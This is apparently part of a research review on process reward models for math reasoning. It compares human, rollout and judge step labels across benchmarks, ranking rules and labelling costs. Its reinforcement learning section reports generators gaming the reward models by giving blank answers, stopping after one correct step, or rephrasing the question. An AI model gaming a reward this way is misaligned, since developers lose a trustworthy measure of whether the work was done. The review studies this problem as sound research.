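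The best-of-8 lead is also much less certain than the ProcessBench one. Most of it comes from Minerva Math, a set of 272 undergraduate science and mathematics problems. The PRM trained on the new rollout labels scored 41.9% there and the one trained on human labels scored 37.1%, a difference of 13 problems. On the other six sets, the rollout-trained PRM led by an average of 0.4 points. None of the four PRMs did as well as majority voting.

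The team's other best-of-N tests included the PRMs trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels and on PRM800K:

| Test | *Math-Shepherd* labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, 7-billion-parameter generator | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Best-of-8, 72-billion-parameter generator | 69.5% | 69.4% |
| Best-of-64, 7-billion-parameter generator | 54.9% | 55.2% |
| Best-of-8 on Chinese problems, 7-billion-parameter generator | 80.0% | 79.6% |
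| Best-of-8 on Chinese problems, 72-billion-parameter generator | 82.6% | 82.4% |

The two PRMs were never more than 0.6 points apart, although their F1 scores on ProcessBench were 28.9 and 56.5. A PRM can evidently be much better at finding errors without being noticeably better at picking solutions with correct answers.

### Easy problems and olympiad problems

The averages on ProcessBench hide a large difference between easy and hard problems. These are the F1 scores on each subset:

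| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels from *Math-Shepherd* | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| New rollout labels | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Judge labels | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

Of the four PRMs, the one trained on the new rollout labels did best on grade-school problems. Value and validity should agree most closely on these problems, since a good completer nearly always reaches the right answer from correct steps and a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. PRM800K also contains no grade-school problems, which may have held back the PRM trained on it.

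Both PRMs trained on rollout labels did badly on the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench. The PRM trained on the new labels found the error in 12.7% of the flawed solutions and passed only 41.3% of the flawless ones. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels found the error in only 7.4% of the flawed solutions, but passed 93.8% of the flawless ones. The PRM trained on human labels found the error in 35.7% of the flawed solutions and passed 87.3% of the flawless ones.

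Like the SCAN PRM, the PRM trained on the new labels rejected much correct work on hard problems, which suggests that it too had learned to predict value. It is less clear why the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels approved nearly everything. Its training data covered only GSM8K and MATH, but that does not seem enough to explain this, because the PRM trained on PRM800K, which covers only MATH, did much better on olympiad problems.

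Zhang and colleagues suggest that more data helps PRMs trained on rollout labels, because F1 rose from 28.9 with 440,000 samples to 40.1 with 860,000. But the two sets also differed in their problems, solutions and completers. In another of their experiments, a PRM trained on 3 million samples with rollout labels scored 40.2, so more than tripling the data barely improved the score. This suggests that the quality of the labels, rather than their number, limited the PRM's performance.

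### Why best-of-N and ProcessBench disagree

Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal with three findings, which they interpret as signs that best-of-N rewards the wrong ability.

Human annotators checked the steps of solutions sampled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that had reached the right answer. They found errors in 5.1% of these solutions on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. Best-of-N gives a process reward model (PRM) full credit for choosing any solution with the right answer, so a PRM can lose points by detecting these errors. Suppose that only one of eight solutions to a hard problem has the right answer, and that it gets there through an invalid step. A PRM that detects the step will give that solution a low score and may choose one with a wrong answer, so it can do worse than a PRM that misses the step and chooses the flawed solution.

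They then measured how often each PRM found the error in the ProcessBench solutions that had a right answer but a flawed step:

| Training labels | Errors found | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels from *Math-Shepherd* | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| New rollout labels | 22.2% | 65.9% |
| Judge labels | 26.2% | 65.3% |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 38.2% | 64.9% |

In the last three rows, best-of-8 accuracy falls as the PRM gets better at finding these errors. The team conclude that tolerance of flawed solutions inflates best-of-8 scores. The first row does not fit this explanation, since the most tolerant PRM had the lowest best-of-8 accuracy. The error rates are also rough, because they average four subsets equally and one has only seven solutions.

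Another problem is that, if this explanation were right, the human-label PRM should lose the most ground on problem sets where solutions with right answers often contain flawed steps. Of the best-of-8 sets for which the team measured this, OlympiadBench had the highest rate, at 27.4%, yet the human-label PRM scored slightly higher there than the PRM trained on the new rollout labels (44.0% against 43.6%). Flawed solutions with right answers certainly make best-of-N a poor test of whether a PRM can find errors, but it is less certain that they caused the reversal.

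Third, Zhang and colleagues found that four public PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step normally states the answer, so a PRM that usually scores it lowest is ranking solutions largely by their answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers who optimize for best-of-N end up with PRMs that behave like ORMs.

This may be true of those four PRMs, but it doesn't explain the difference between rollout and human labels. When the team trained their own base model on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels, it gave the last step the lowest score in 9.8% of solutions, compared with 26.8% when they used PRM800K. The highest rates, 54.6% and 52.9%, came from the two EurusPRM models, which are implicit PRMs that learn from outcome labels. They also had the lowest best-of-8 accuracy of the PRMs tested, at 61.6% and 62.0%, so focusing on the final answer had not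 helped them choose correct answers.

### The effect of the scoring rule

The best-of-8 ranking also depends on how the tester combines the step scores. The results above use the product, but Zhang and colleagues also tried the lowest score and the last score:

| Training labels | Product | Lowest score | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels from *Math-Shepherd* | 64.3% | 64.9% | 65.4% |
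| New rollout labels | 65.9% | 64.1% | 66.7% |
| Judge labels | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 65.6% | 64.7% |

The human labels do 1.5 points better than the new rollout labels when solutions are ranked by their lowest step score, and the two tests no longer give conflicting results for them. When solutions are ranked by their last step score instead, the rollout labels do 2.0 points better and are the only ones to beat majority voting.

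This pattern fits the team's argument that the last score is the best summary for a PRM that has learned to estimate value. For a PRM that judges each step separately, an early mistake may not affect the last step's score, so using only that score ignores useful information.

At the last step, a rollout label is an outcome label, so using only the last score turns the PRM into something close to an ORM with extra training on partial solutions. The team acknowledge that PRMs were not meant to be used this way.

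A later test suggests caution about differences of this size. Cinquin and colleagues compared the same scoring rules on 23 sets of problems, using the PRM that the Qwen team had trained on filtered labels. The last score did best at 72.7%, but its leads over the lowest score (72.2%) and the product (72.0%) were not statistically significant. On the Qwen team's seven sets, the product had beaten the last score by 1.5 points with the same PRM.

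### What the Qwen comparison isolates

The reward models trained on judge labels and on the new rollout labels used the same problems, solutions, base model and number of samples, so the gap between their ProcessBench scores comes from the labels. The model trained on judge labels scored 20.0 points higher on OlympiadBench and 16.3 points higher on Omni-MATH, while the one trained on rollout labels scored 13.1 points higher on GSM8K.

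This result may not hold for every judge and completer. The judge was a general model with 72 billion parameters, and a weaker one would have made more mistakes. The PRM trained on the judge's labels also did worse than the judge itself, scoring 46.5 on ProcessBench compared with 61.2, mostly because it found fewer errors.

The comparison with human labels is much less clean. PRM800K differs from the other sets in several ways besides having human labels:

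- *Problems.* All of them come from MATH.
- *Solutions.* A generator built from GPT-4 wrote them, while Qwen models wrote the solutions in the two larger sets.
- *Selection.* OpenAI mostly chose solutions with wrong answers that had fooled an earlier PRM.
- *Rules.* The labelers also rejected dead ends and steps that took too long to check.
- *Size.* The set is smaller, although "samples" may be a misleading measure. Zhang and colleagues count 264,000 samples in PRM800K, but OpenAI's final dataset has only about 75,000 solutions.

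Some of these differences should have put the human labels at a disadvantage. Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions in ProcessBench, so PRM800K had the same kind of mismatch between training and test solutions that *Math-Shepherd* blamed for PRM800K's poor results in 2023. PRM800K also had fewer samples and only one source of problems. The human labels still won by 16.4 points, so their accuracy was probably a real advantage.

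However, OpenAI's selection of convincing wrong answers probably helped. Training on these answers exposes a PRM to errors that are hard to notice, and ProcessBench tests whether it can find such errors. Researchers could select solutions in the same way and then label them with rollouts. Without that experiment, we can't tell how much of the 16.4 points came from the human labels rather than the choice of solutions.

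Among automatic labels, the disadvantage also seems specific to unprocessed rollout labels. Ding and colleagues describe a significant gap between synthetic and human-annotated data, but their cleaned rollout labels scored slightly higher than PRM800K, and consensus filtering did much better than either. The August 2026 overview *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* similarly concludes that automatic step labels can still lag behind judge or human labels and that filtering can make them more reliable, but it cites only one paper from 2025 for this.

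### Results on PRMBench

ProcessBench tests only whether a PRM can find the first error. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to test which kinds of error a PRM notices. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include a particular flaw, such as a redundant step, a contradiction or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 cases in nine categories. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct.

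The categories form three groups. *Simplicity* covers redundant and circular steps, *soundness* covers false or inconsistent ones, and *sensitivity* covers missing conditions and subtle traps, along with a check that the PRM accepts several correct solutions to the same problem. The overall score is meant to correct for a PRM's general tendency to approve or reject steps. She and colleagues later tested the Qwen team's PRM800K model on the same benchmark, and its scores appear in the third row:

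| PRM | Labels | Overall | Simplicity | Soundness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, from Mistral-7B | Rollout | 47.0 | 47.1 | 45.7 | 60.7 |
| PRM800K, from Llemma-7B | Human | 52.0 | 51.4 | 50.9 | 66.0 |
| PRM800K, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human | 58.3 | 48.2 | 62.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Filtered rollout | 65.5 | 52.1 | 71.0 | 75.5 |
| People | – | 83.8 | 81.0 | 84.3 | 86.0 |

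Both PRMs trained on human labels from PRM800K scored higher than Math-Shepherd, which was trained on ordinary rollout labels. But the two PRM800K models, which had different base models, scored 6.3 points apart, while the weaker one beat Math-Shepherd by only 5.0 points. Differences between base models could therefore explain most of the lead of human labels.

The group scores are more informative than the totals. The Qwen model trained on PRM800K beat Math-Shepherd by 16.5 points on soundness but by only 1.1 on simplicity. PRM800K's neutral rating covered steps that add nothing, and people who train PRMs often count neutral steps as good. If the Qwen team did this, their PRM got little training signal that redundant steps are a flaw.

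The benchmark also overlaps with PRM800K. Song and colleagues took solutions from both the training and test parts of that dataset, so a PRM trained on it may have seen the original, correct version of a test case. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes all such PRMs from its PRMBench results for this reason. Familiarity could help a PRM notice the altered step, or it could lead the PRM to approve that step because it resembles one with a positive label. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B does not have this possible advantage, but it beat the model trained from the same base on PRM800K's human labels by 7.2 points.

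### Two sets of labels for the same solutions

The best way to separate the effect of the labels from that of the solutions is to label the same solutions twice. Gadetsky and colleagues came close to this in 2026. They trained two PRMs from the same base model on the solutions in PRM800K. One was their unsupervised PRM, which relies on the base model's own judgments, and the other learned from the human labels.

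The two PRMs disagreed about many steps. When tested on PRM800K itself, the unsupervised PRM found the human-marked first error in only 33% of the flawed solutions and passed 65% of the flawless ones. But both PRMs averaged about 60% accuracy on best-of-8 over three sets of problems.

The eight public PRMs in the same test, trained on human, rollout, filtered or outcome labels, did less than a point better, although 69.1% of the problems had at least one correct answer among their eight solutions. The researchers repeated the test three times, and some PRMs' scores on Minerva Math had a standard deviation of about two points across repetitions. The differences of one or two points in the Qwen team's comparison look small next to that variation.

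In this experiment, human labels gave no advantage for choosing among eight solutions, even with the solutions held fixed. But the automatic labels came from the model's own judgments rather than rollouts. The researchers don't report a ProcessBench score for their human-label PRM, so the experiment doesn't show how much better human labels would have been for finding errors. A PRM trained on rollout labels for the PRM800K solutions would fill both gaps.

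### Evidence from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a PRM's labels affect both what the generator learns and how it can exploit the reward. The *Math-Shepherd* team found that rewards from their PRM worked better than those from an ORM, but did not try a PRM trained on human labels. Zhang and colleagues did not use their PRMs for reinforcement learning, which they list as an open question.

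Gadetsky and colleagues did compare their two PRMs as sources of reward. They trained three Qwen generators on the harder MATH problems, with three runs for each combination. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of problems, next to the result of rewarding only right final answers:

| Generator | Final-answer reward | PRM with human labels | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8% (before collapse) | 47.3% |
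| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | Collapsed too early to test | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | Collapsed too early to test | 48.6% (before collapse) |

The scores marked "before collapse" come from the last saved version of the generator before it began to exploit the PRM. They slightly overstate the results to expect in practice, since someone training a generator would have to notice the exploitation and stop in time.

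The generators exploited the two PRMs differently. With the human-label PRM, they learned to write an empty or nearly empty response, which still earned a reward of about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct opening step and stop, for a reward of up to 0.99. For instance, when asked for the sum of the solutions to $|2n-7|=3$, it correctly split the equation into two cases and wrote nothing more.

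The way the researchers combined the step rewards probably encouraged this. They rewarded the generator according to roughly the lowest score among its steps, so each further step could lower the reward but not raise it. A PRM that judges only whether steps are correct also won't penalize a correct step with nothing after it.

To find out whether the labels or the training method caused the difference, the researchers had the unsupervised PRM label the PRM800K solutions, then trained a new PRM on those labels the same way they had trained one on the human labels. The generator no longer produced empty responses, but it still exploited the new PRM by writing a complete solution as one long step. The researchers conclude that the pattern of labels mainly determines how a generator exploits a PRM.

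This is the closest thing to a controlled test of labels in reinforcement learning, and the human labels did worse. The result is still narrow because it involved one set of human labels, one family of models and one rule for combining rewards. PRM800K's labelers also never saw an empty response, so the PRM had no labeled examples of how to score one. Adding a reward for right answers on 10% of the data did not solve the problem, and in one case the collapse came sooner.

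Generators can also exploit rollout labels. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a generator with value from a strong prover, it learned to keep rephrasing the question. In both cases, the generator found text that the PRM scored highly but that did not solve the problem.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) raises the question of whether a separate PRM is needed. GRPO samples a group of solutions to each problem and scores each one against the group's average. If four of eight solutions are right, each right solution gets 0.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5, before any rescaling. If four solutions begin with the same step and three of them are right, that step gets a total of 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. If the other four share a different first step and only one is right, their step gets −1. The group in effect serves as a set of rollouts from both steps, so the steps are scored without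 anyone labelling them.

This works only where solutions share text, so it can't compare steps that appear in a single solution. The paper nevertheless argues that the signal is rich enough that explicit step rewards may be unnecessary. A change to GRPO based on the same analysis beat the standard version in 15 of 20 comparisons. A PRM trained on rollout labels would be worth training only if it added something to this signal, which already resembles a rollout count.

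### Choosing labels for each use

For ranking solutions by their final answers, rollout labels are at least as good as human labels when the PRM judges solutions from another generator. Testers should use the last score or compare several scoring rules on separate problems. The choice of labels usually changes accuracy by no more than two points, and the choice between a PRM and an ORM may not matter much either. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter ORM reached 68.9% on best-of-8, and their PRM of the same size reached 69.3%. OpenAI got much larger gains from human labels, but its PRM ranked solutions from the same kind of generator that had produced the solutions its labelers read. Human labels may help with ranking only under that condition.

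Human labels are clearly better than unprocessed rollout labels for locating errors on anything harder than grade-school arithmetic. The size of their advantage is uncertain because of how OpenAI chose its solutions, but the gap on olympiad problems is too large to dismiss. Among the PRMs tested here, those trained on filtered rollout labels do better still, so a developer who wants a model to find errors has little reason to train on PRM800K alone.

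No study described here directly compares human and rollout labels for training a generator, so the evidence does not favour either. If a program can check the answers, rewarding correct answers is the safer starting point, and a step reward should be used only if it does better in a trial run. PRM800K's labels are a risky choice as the only source of reward, because two of the three generators quickly learned to score well with the PRM trained on those labels by giving blank responses.

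## What each kind of label costs and where it can be obtained

PRM800K is free to download, but new labels are needed for new problems or for a new generator that makes different mistakes. Human labels cost far more than labels computed from rollouts, but rollouts work only on tasks whose outcome a program can check.

### The price of people's time

PRM800K stores the time that each labeler spent on each solution. In the sample record about 20!, the labeler took 278 seconds to give seven ratings, or about 40 seconds each. This may not be typical, because it is a single record and the labeler also had to rate four alternatives to the faulty step. Lightman and colleagues give no average, so a range is safer. The 1,085,590 labels they collected would have taken about 3,000 hours at 10 seconds per label, or about 12,000 hours at 40 seconds.

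Training used only about 800,000 of those labels, so people produced roughly 1.36 labels for each one used. Some of the rest were for quality control, which used 10 to 20 problems in each of the ten rounds, in addition to the initial screening. At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, the labelling would have cost between $120,000 and $480,000, or 15 to 60 cents per label used. This excludes recruitment, software and the researchers' time.

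*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports the cost of a simpler kind of human label, in which a person picks the better of two answers. Each choice took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

Labelling steps in harder mathematics costs much more. *Hard2Verify* took 500 hours to label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, including three rounds of review. That is about 16 minutes per step, or two and a half hours per solution. At $40 an hour, each step would cost about $11, and people with the necessary training may well charge more. Labelling 800,000 steps at this pace would take about 215,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work for one person.

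Human step labels also require more judgments than human outcome labels. For $N$ problems with $n$ solutions each and $m$ steps per solution, *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) counts $Nnm$ judgments for step labels and $Nn$ for outcome labels. If each problem has one known answer, people need to supply only $N$ answers, and a program can then label the outcomes of any number of solutions.

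The last saving is real, but the factor of $m$ is doubtful when there is no answer to compare, because a person must then read the steps anyway.

### Choosing the solutions that people label

OpenAI tried to get more from each label by showing people convincing wrong answers. To estimate how much this helped, Lightman and colleagues ran an experiment in which their large PRM took the place of the labelers:

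1. They trained a small PRM, the selector, on one solution to each problem.
2. The selector scored 1,000 solutions to each problem.
3. For each training set, they chose a fixed number of solutions per problem. Of these, 80% were the wrong-answer solutions with the highest scores, and 20% were the highest-scoring solutions that remained, whether right or wrong.
4. The large PRM labelled the chosen solutions, and the team trained new small PRMs on the labels.

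They repeated this with training sets of different sizes and compared the results with training on randomly chosen solutions. From the slopes of the two trend lines, they estimated that selection made labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. The result for the largest selected set, with 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below its trend line. Their best explanation is that 200 is a large share of the 1,000 solutions available, so the selection was less strict and the solutions less varied.

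The saving in human hours could be smaller than 2.6-fold, because a person probably takes longer to find a subtle mistake than an obvious one. A PRM scores both in the same amount of time. The experiment counted labels, so it could not measure this difference.

Lightman and colleagues also tried retraining the selector as new labels came in. The process became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting PRMs were no better. The team had also retrained their PRM between rounds while collecting PRM800K, so this result raises doubts about whether that helped. They still expect some form of retraining to help, but say they have no concrete evidence for it. Testing the idea with human labelers would have cost too much.

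### The price of rollouts

Labeling every step of a ten-step solution takes 80 completions at eight rollouts per step. A binary search for the first error checks about four partial solutions, which takes about 32 completions.

The search saves more text than these counts suggest, because completions from early steps are longer. Suppose that the first error is in step 7 and that every completed solution has ten steps of equal length. The search checks the solution after steps 5, 8, 7 and 6, so the completer generates 8 × (5 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 112 steps. Checking after every step would require 8 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 360 steps. OmegaPRM saves even more because it also reuses its rollouts.

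Two published figures help estimate the cost of completions. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports paying $2.40 an hour for an H200, a graphics processor used to run large models. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100, the H200's predecessor, answered about 627 short requests a minute. At the H200's price and the H100's speed, a dollar buys about 15,700 requests.

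In those requests, the model judged an agent's steps. Finishing a mathematics solution may take longer, so the table gives a range for rollouts, from the cost of one such request to ten times that. The human figures use the same $40 wage as before.

| Labels for a ten-step solution | Work | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| People, MATH problems | 2 to 9 minutes, including discarded labels | $1.50 to $6 |
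| People, olympiad problems | 2.7 hours, including reviews | $110 |
| Rollouts after every step | 80 completions | 0.5 to 5 cents |
| Rollouts with binary search | 32 completions | 0.2 to 2 cents |

On these assumptions, human labels for MATH solutions cost between 30 and 1,200 times as much as rollouts after every step. Consensus filtering discards about 60% of the solutions, so it would multiply the rollout cost per usable solution by 2.5. It would also add the cost of the judge, but human labels would still cost more.

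In 2023, *Math-Shepherd* described the computing for rollouts as heavy but still much cheaper than human labelling, without giving figures for either. It predicted that faster inference software would reduce the burden. Inference has since become much cheaper, while hiring a mathematician has not. However, a reasoning model may now write thousands of tokens before it answers, so a single rollout from such a model can cost far more than the amount assumed in the table.

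Large collections still need many rollouts. The set of image-based problems that Li and colleagues studied has 3.17 million labelled steps with 16 rollouts each, or about 51 million completions. At the rates above, these would cost between $3,200 and $32,000, plus the added cost of the images. Li and colleagues found that a PRM trained on a well-chosen tenth of the data was as good as one trained on all of it, and took 95.5% less computation to train. But they used the rollout counts to choose that tenth, so someone had to pay for all the rollouts first. A developer who wanted to save on rollouts would have to label fewer solutions from the start. A PRM trained on a random quarter of the set did only moderately worse than one trained on all of it.

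The cheaper automatic labels also did at least as well as human labels when the task was to rank solutions. Luo and colleagues tested both kinds in weighted votes on MATH-500. With OmegaPRM's automatic labels, Gemini Pro solved 69.4% of the problems and Gemma 2 27B solved 58.2%, compared with 67.6% and 57.2% with PRM800K's human labels. The differences are nine and five problems, so the automatic labels showed no disadvantage in this test, but little advantage either.

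### What each method needs

An outcome label requires a known answer and a program that can recognize it. A rollout label also requires a completer that sometimes succeeds, because otherwise every step gets a 0. Luo and colleagues list the need for a known answer as a limitation and say the method would have to change for open-ended tasks.

Rollouts can also label steps when the answer is not a number, as long as a program can check it. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), a model reasons about faulty code and writes a test that should expose the bug. A program can run the test and check whether it triggers the bug and states the correct expected output. The method labels a step by comparing its rollout success rate with the rate just before it. For the first step, or when no earlier rollout succeeded, at least half of the rollouts must succeed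 for a positive label.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does without rollouts but still needs the known outcome. Its reward model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards only the final prediction. The idea is that the model will learn to check the steps in order to predict the outcome correctly. This depends on the outcome being hard to predict without checking the steps, the same condition Uesato and colleagues attached to their ORM.

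Judge labels need a model that can recognize a bad step, but no known answer. Human labels need people who can follow each step, and enough of them to label a useful number of solutions. OpenAI's method for getting more from each human label also needs known answers, because the team used them to find the wrong solutions. With a set of unchecked proofs, a PRM could still pick out the convincing ones, but nobody would know in advance which of those were wrong. The method's 2.6-fold gain may therefore be unavailable where only people can provide labels.

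### Proofs

A proof has no final answer for a rollout to reach, because the statement to be proved is already in the question. The proof is correct only if every step follows from what came before.

PRMs trained on problems with short answers do badly on open-ended problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered rollout labels, scored 78.3 at finding errors on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*, where 78.5% of the questions are open-ended. The weaker models in that test marked nearly every step as correct. Hard2Verify's olympiad solutions were also harder than ProcessBench's and came from stronger models, so the missing final answer explains only part of the drop.

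*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) obtained step labels for proofs without human annotators. Claude models wrote proofs in ordinary language for about 17,800 theorems that already had formal statements, and paired every step with a formal version in Lean. The models never received Lean's response, so they could not repair their mistakes. Lean checked the formal steps, and a second model classified the first failure in a proof as either a mathematical error or only a problem with the formal code. The final dataset has 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labelled steps.

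The team used this set to train a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before it labels the steps, and trained the same model on PRM800K with the same number of updates. The scores below use a different measure for each test, so they are comparable only within a row:

| Test | Before training | PRM800K | LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (new proofs with Lean labels) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
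| *Hard2Verify* (olympiad solutions) | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench (planted errors) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench (mostly problems with short answers) | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The Lean labels did better on proofs, while the human labels did much better on ProcessBench. Each set helped most on the kind of text it contained. PRM800K has no comparable collection of proofs, so the experiment cannot show whether Lean labels are better than human labels for the same proofs.

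Some of the Lean labels are also wrong. Before the final filtering, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check 99 proofs without seeing the labels. Claude disputed only one of the 52 proofs that Lean had passed, but found no error in 20 of the 47 that Lean had rejected. The team then removed the proofs whose first failure seemed to come from the formal code. Even in the two largest remaining groups, Claude considered 13 of 30 rejected steps sound. Most of these steps were probably correct but had faulty Lean versions. LeanPRM-Bench's labels come from the same process, so the advantage on that benchmark deserves less weight, but the gains on the two olympiad tests are not measured with Lean labels.

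### Questions that depend on evidence

For questions about the world, a known answer may not show whether the steps were correct. Suppose someone asks a model where a film's director was born. The model looks up another person with the same name who happens to come from the same city, and gives the right answer. Rollouts from that step would also reach the right answer, so a label based on them would mark the mistaken step as correct.

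*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to judge each step in 31,728 attempts at questions that require several searches. The judge labeled each step according to whether it was logical and whether the retrieved documents supported it. Unlike PRM800K's labelers, it kept labeling after the first error, because an attempt can recover through a later search.

Kim and colleagues used the resulting PRM to help train a question-answering model, which gave exactly the right answer to 34.5% of questions on average. A version trained from final-answer scores alone reached 32.7%. They had used judge labels to reduce unsupported steps, but the 1.8-point gain in correct answers doesn't measure how many of those steps the training removed.

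People can make the same judgment when they have the source. In *GRACE* (2026), annotators mark each step as faithful or unfaithful to a given text, explain any error and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. This labeling requires careful readers and is slow for long sources.

A judge may also have to search for evidence. *Features as Rewards* estimates the cost of having Gemini 2.5 Pro check answers on the web during 300 reinforcement learning updates. At $35 per thousand searches and 32,768 answers per update, the searches alone would have cost $344,064. The paper instead used rewards based on a model's internal features, which cost $3,818. These were not step labels, but at the same price, searching once for every step would cost 3.5 cents per step, several times the cost of a rollout label in the table above.

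### Agents

Rollouts are hard to use with agents that act in the world, because some actions can't be undone. Rollouts remain possible when the environment is a simulation or a copy that researchers can reset.

People can read a record of the agent's actions, but they find the individual steps harder to judge than the result. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an automatic checker agreed less with human labels of the process than of the outcome in all three settings tested. The paper attributes this to judgments of the process being more subjective. Outcomes are also hard to judge. An expert who rechecked 30 apparently successful attempts from an existing human-labelled set judged 8 of them to be failures. In one of these, the task required a desktop screenshot and the agent had chosen a mobile one.

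Reading a step cannot settle every question about it. For *ARBOR* (2026), a study of failures in long reasoning, four researchers judged whether a model had abandoned a line of work too soon. In 11 cases, about an eighth of those they saw, they could not decide whether the abandoned line was still workable. If the task has a checkable outcome, rollouts from the point of abandonment could help answer this question about value.

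Labelling agents' work by hand is also slow. For *OSReward* (2026), six annotators and three reviewers spent about 800 hours judging agents that operate computers, and they judged whole attempts, not steps. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool in which a model labels the steps first and people then answer the same questions. Two models agreed on 91% of labels in one set, with a kappa of 0.82. This agreement shows that the questions are clear enough for models to answer consistently, but two models can make the same mistake.

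Judges are fast enough to label steps during training. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, each update of the agent took about 506 seconds with the 8-billion-parameter judge running on its own H100. Generating the agent's actions took about three quarters of that time. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, the method used the judge only on failed attempts, so requests per update fell from about 116 to 14 as the agent improved.

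### When few people can check the result

AI systems now produce proofs for long-standing open problems, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe checking such proofs as a growing bottleneck. A large set of human step labels cannot be obtained for proofs at this level. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a checking agent on only 21 research-grade proofs that experts had judged valid or invalid.

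The 1,860 labels in *Hard2Verify* are far too few to replace PRM800K, but they are enough to measure a judge's error rate fairly well. If the rate were 10% and the labels were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points. Labels within a solution are related, so the true margin is wider. The result would apply only to proofs that the annotators could follow, and a judge might do worse on others.

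Help from models lets people follow more of the reasoning they label, but makes their judgments somewhat less independent. Annotators for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) see model-written checks and predictions of the first error next to each proof. They are instructed not to trust these by default and to rely on their own mathematical judgment. If an annotator cannot follow a step without the model's explanation, the human label partly reflects how persuasive that explanation was.

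Once Lean accepts a formal proof, nobody has to check its steps for validity, but someone must still confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so checking it is a better use of an expert's time than labelling thousands of steps.

People can also judge whether a step is explained well enough for another person to check, which Lean does not test. PRM800K's labelers did this when they rejected true steps that needed pencil and paper to check. Their limit of about 30 seconds would rule out most research mathematics, but labels made under a longer limit set by specialists could train a generator to write proofs that more people can follow.
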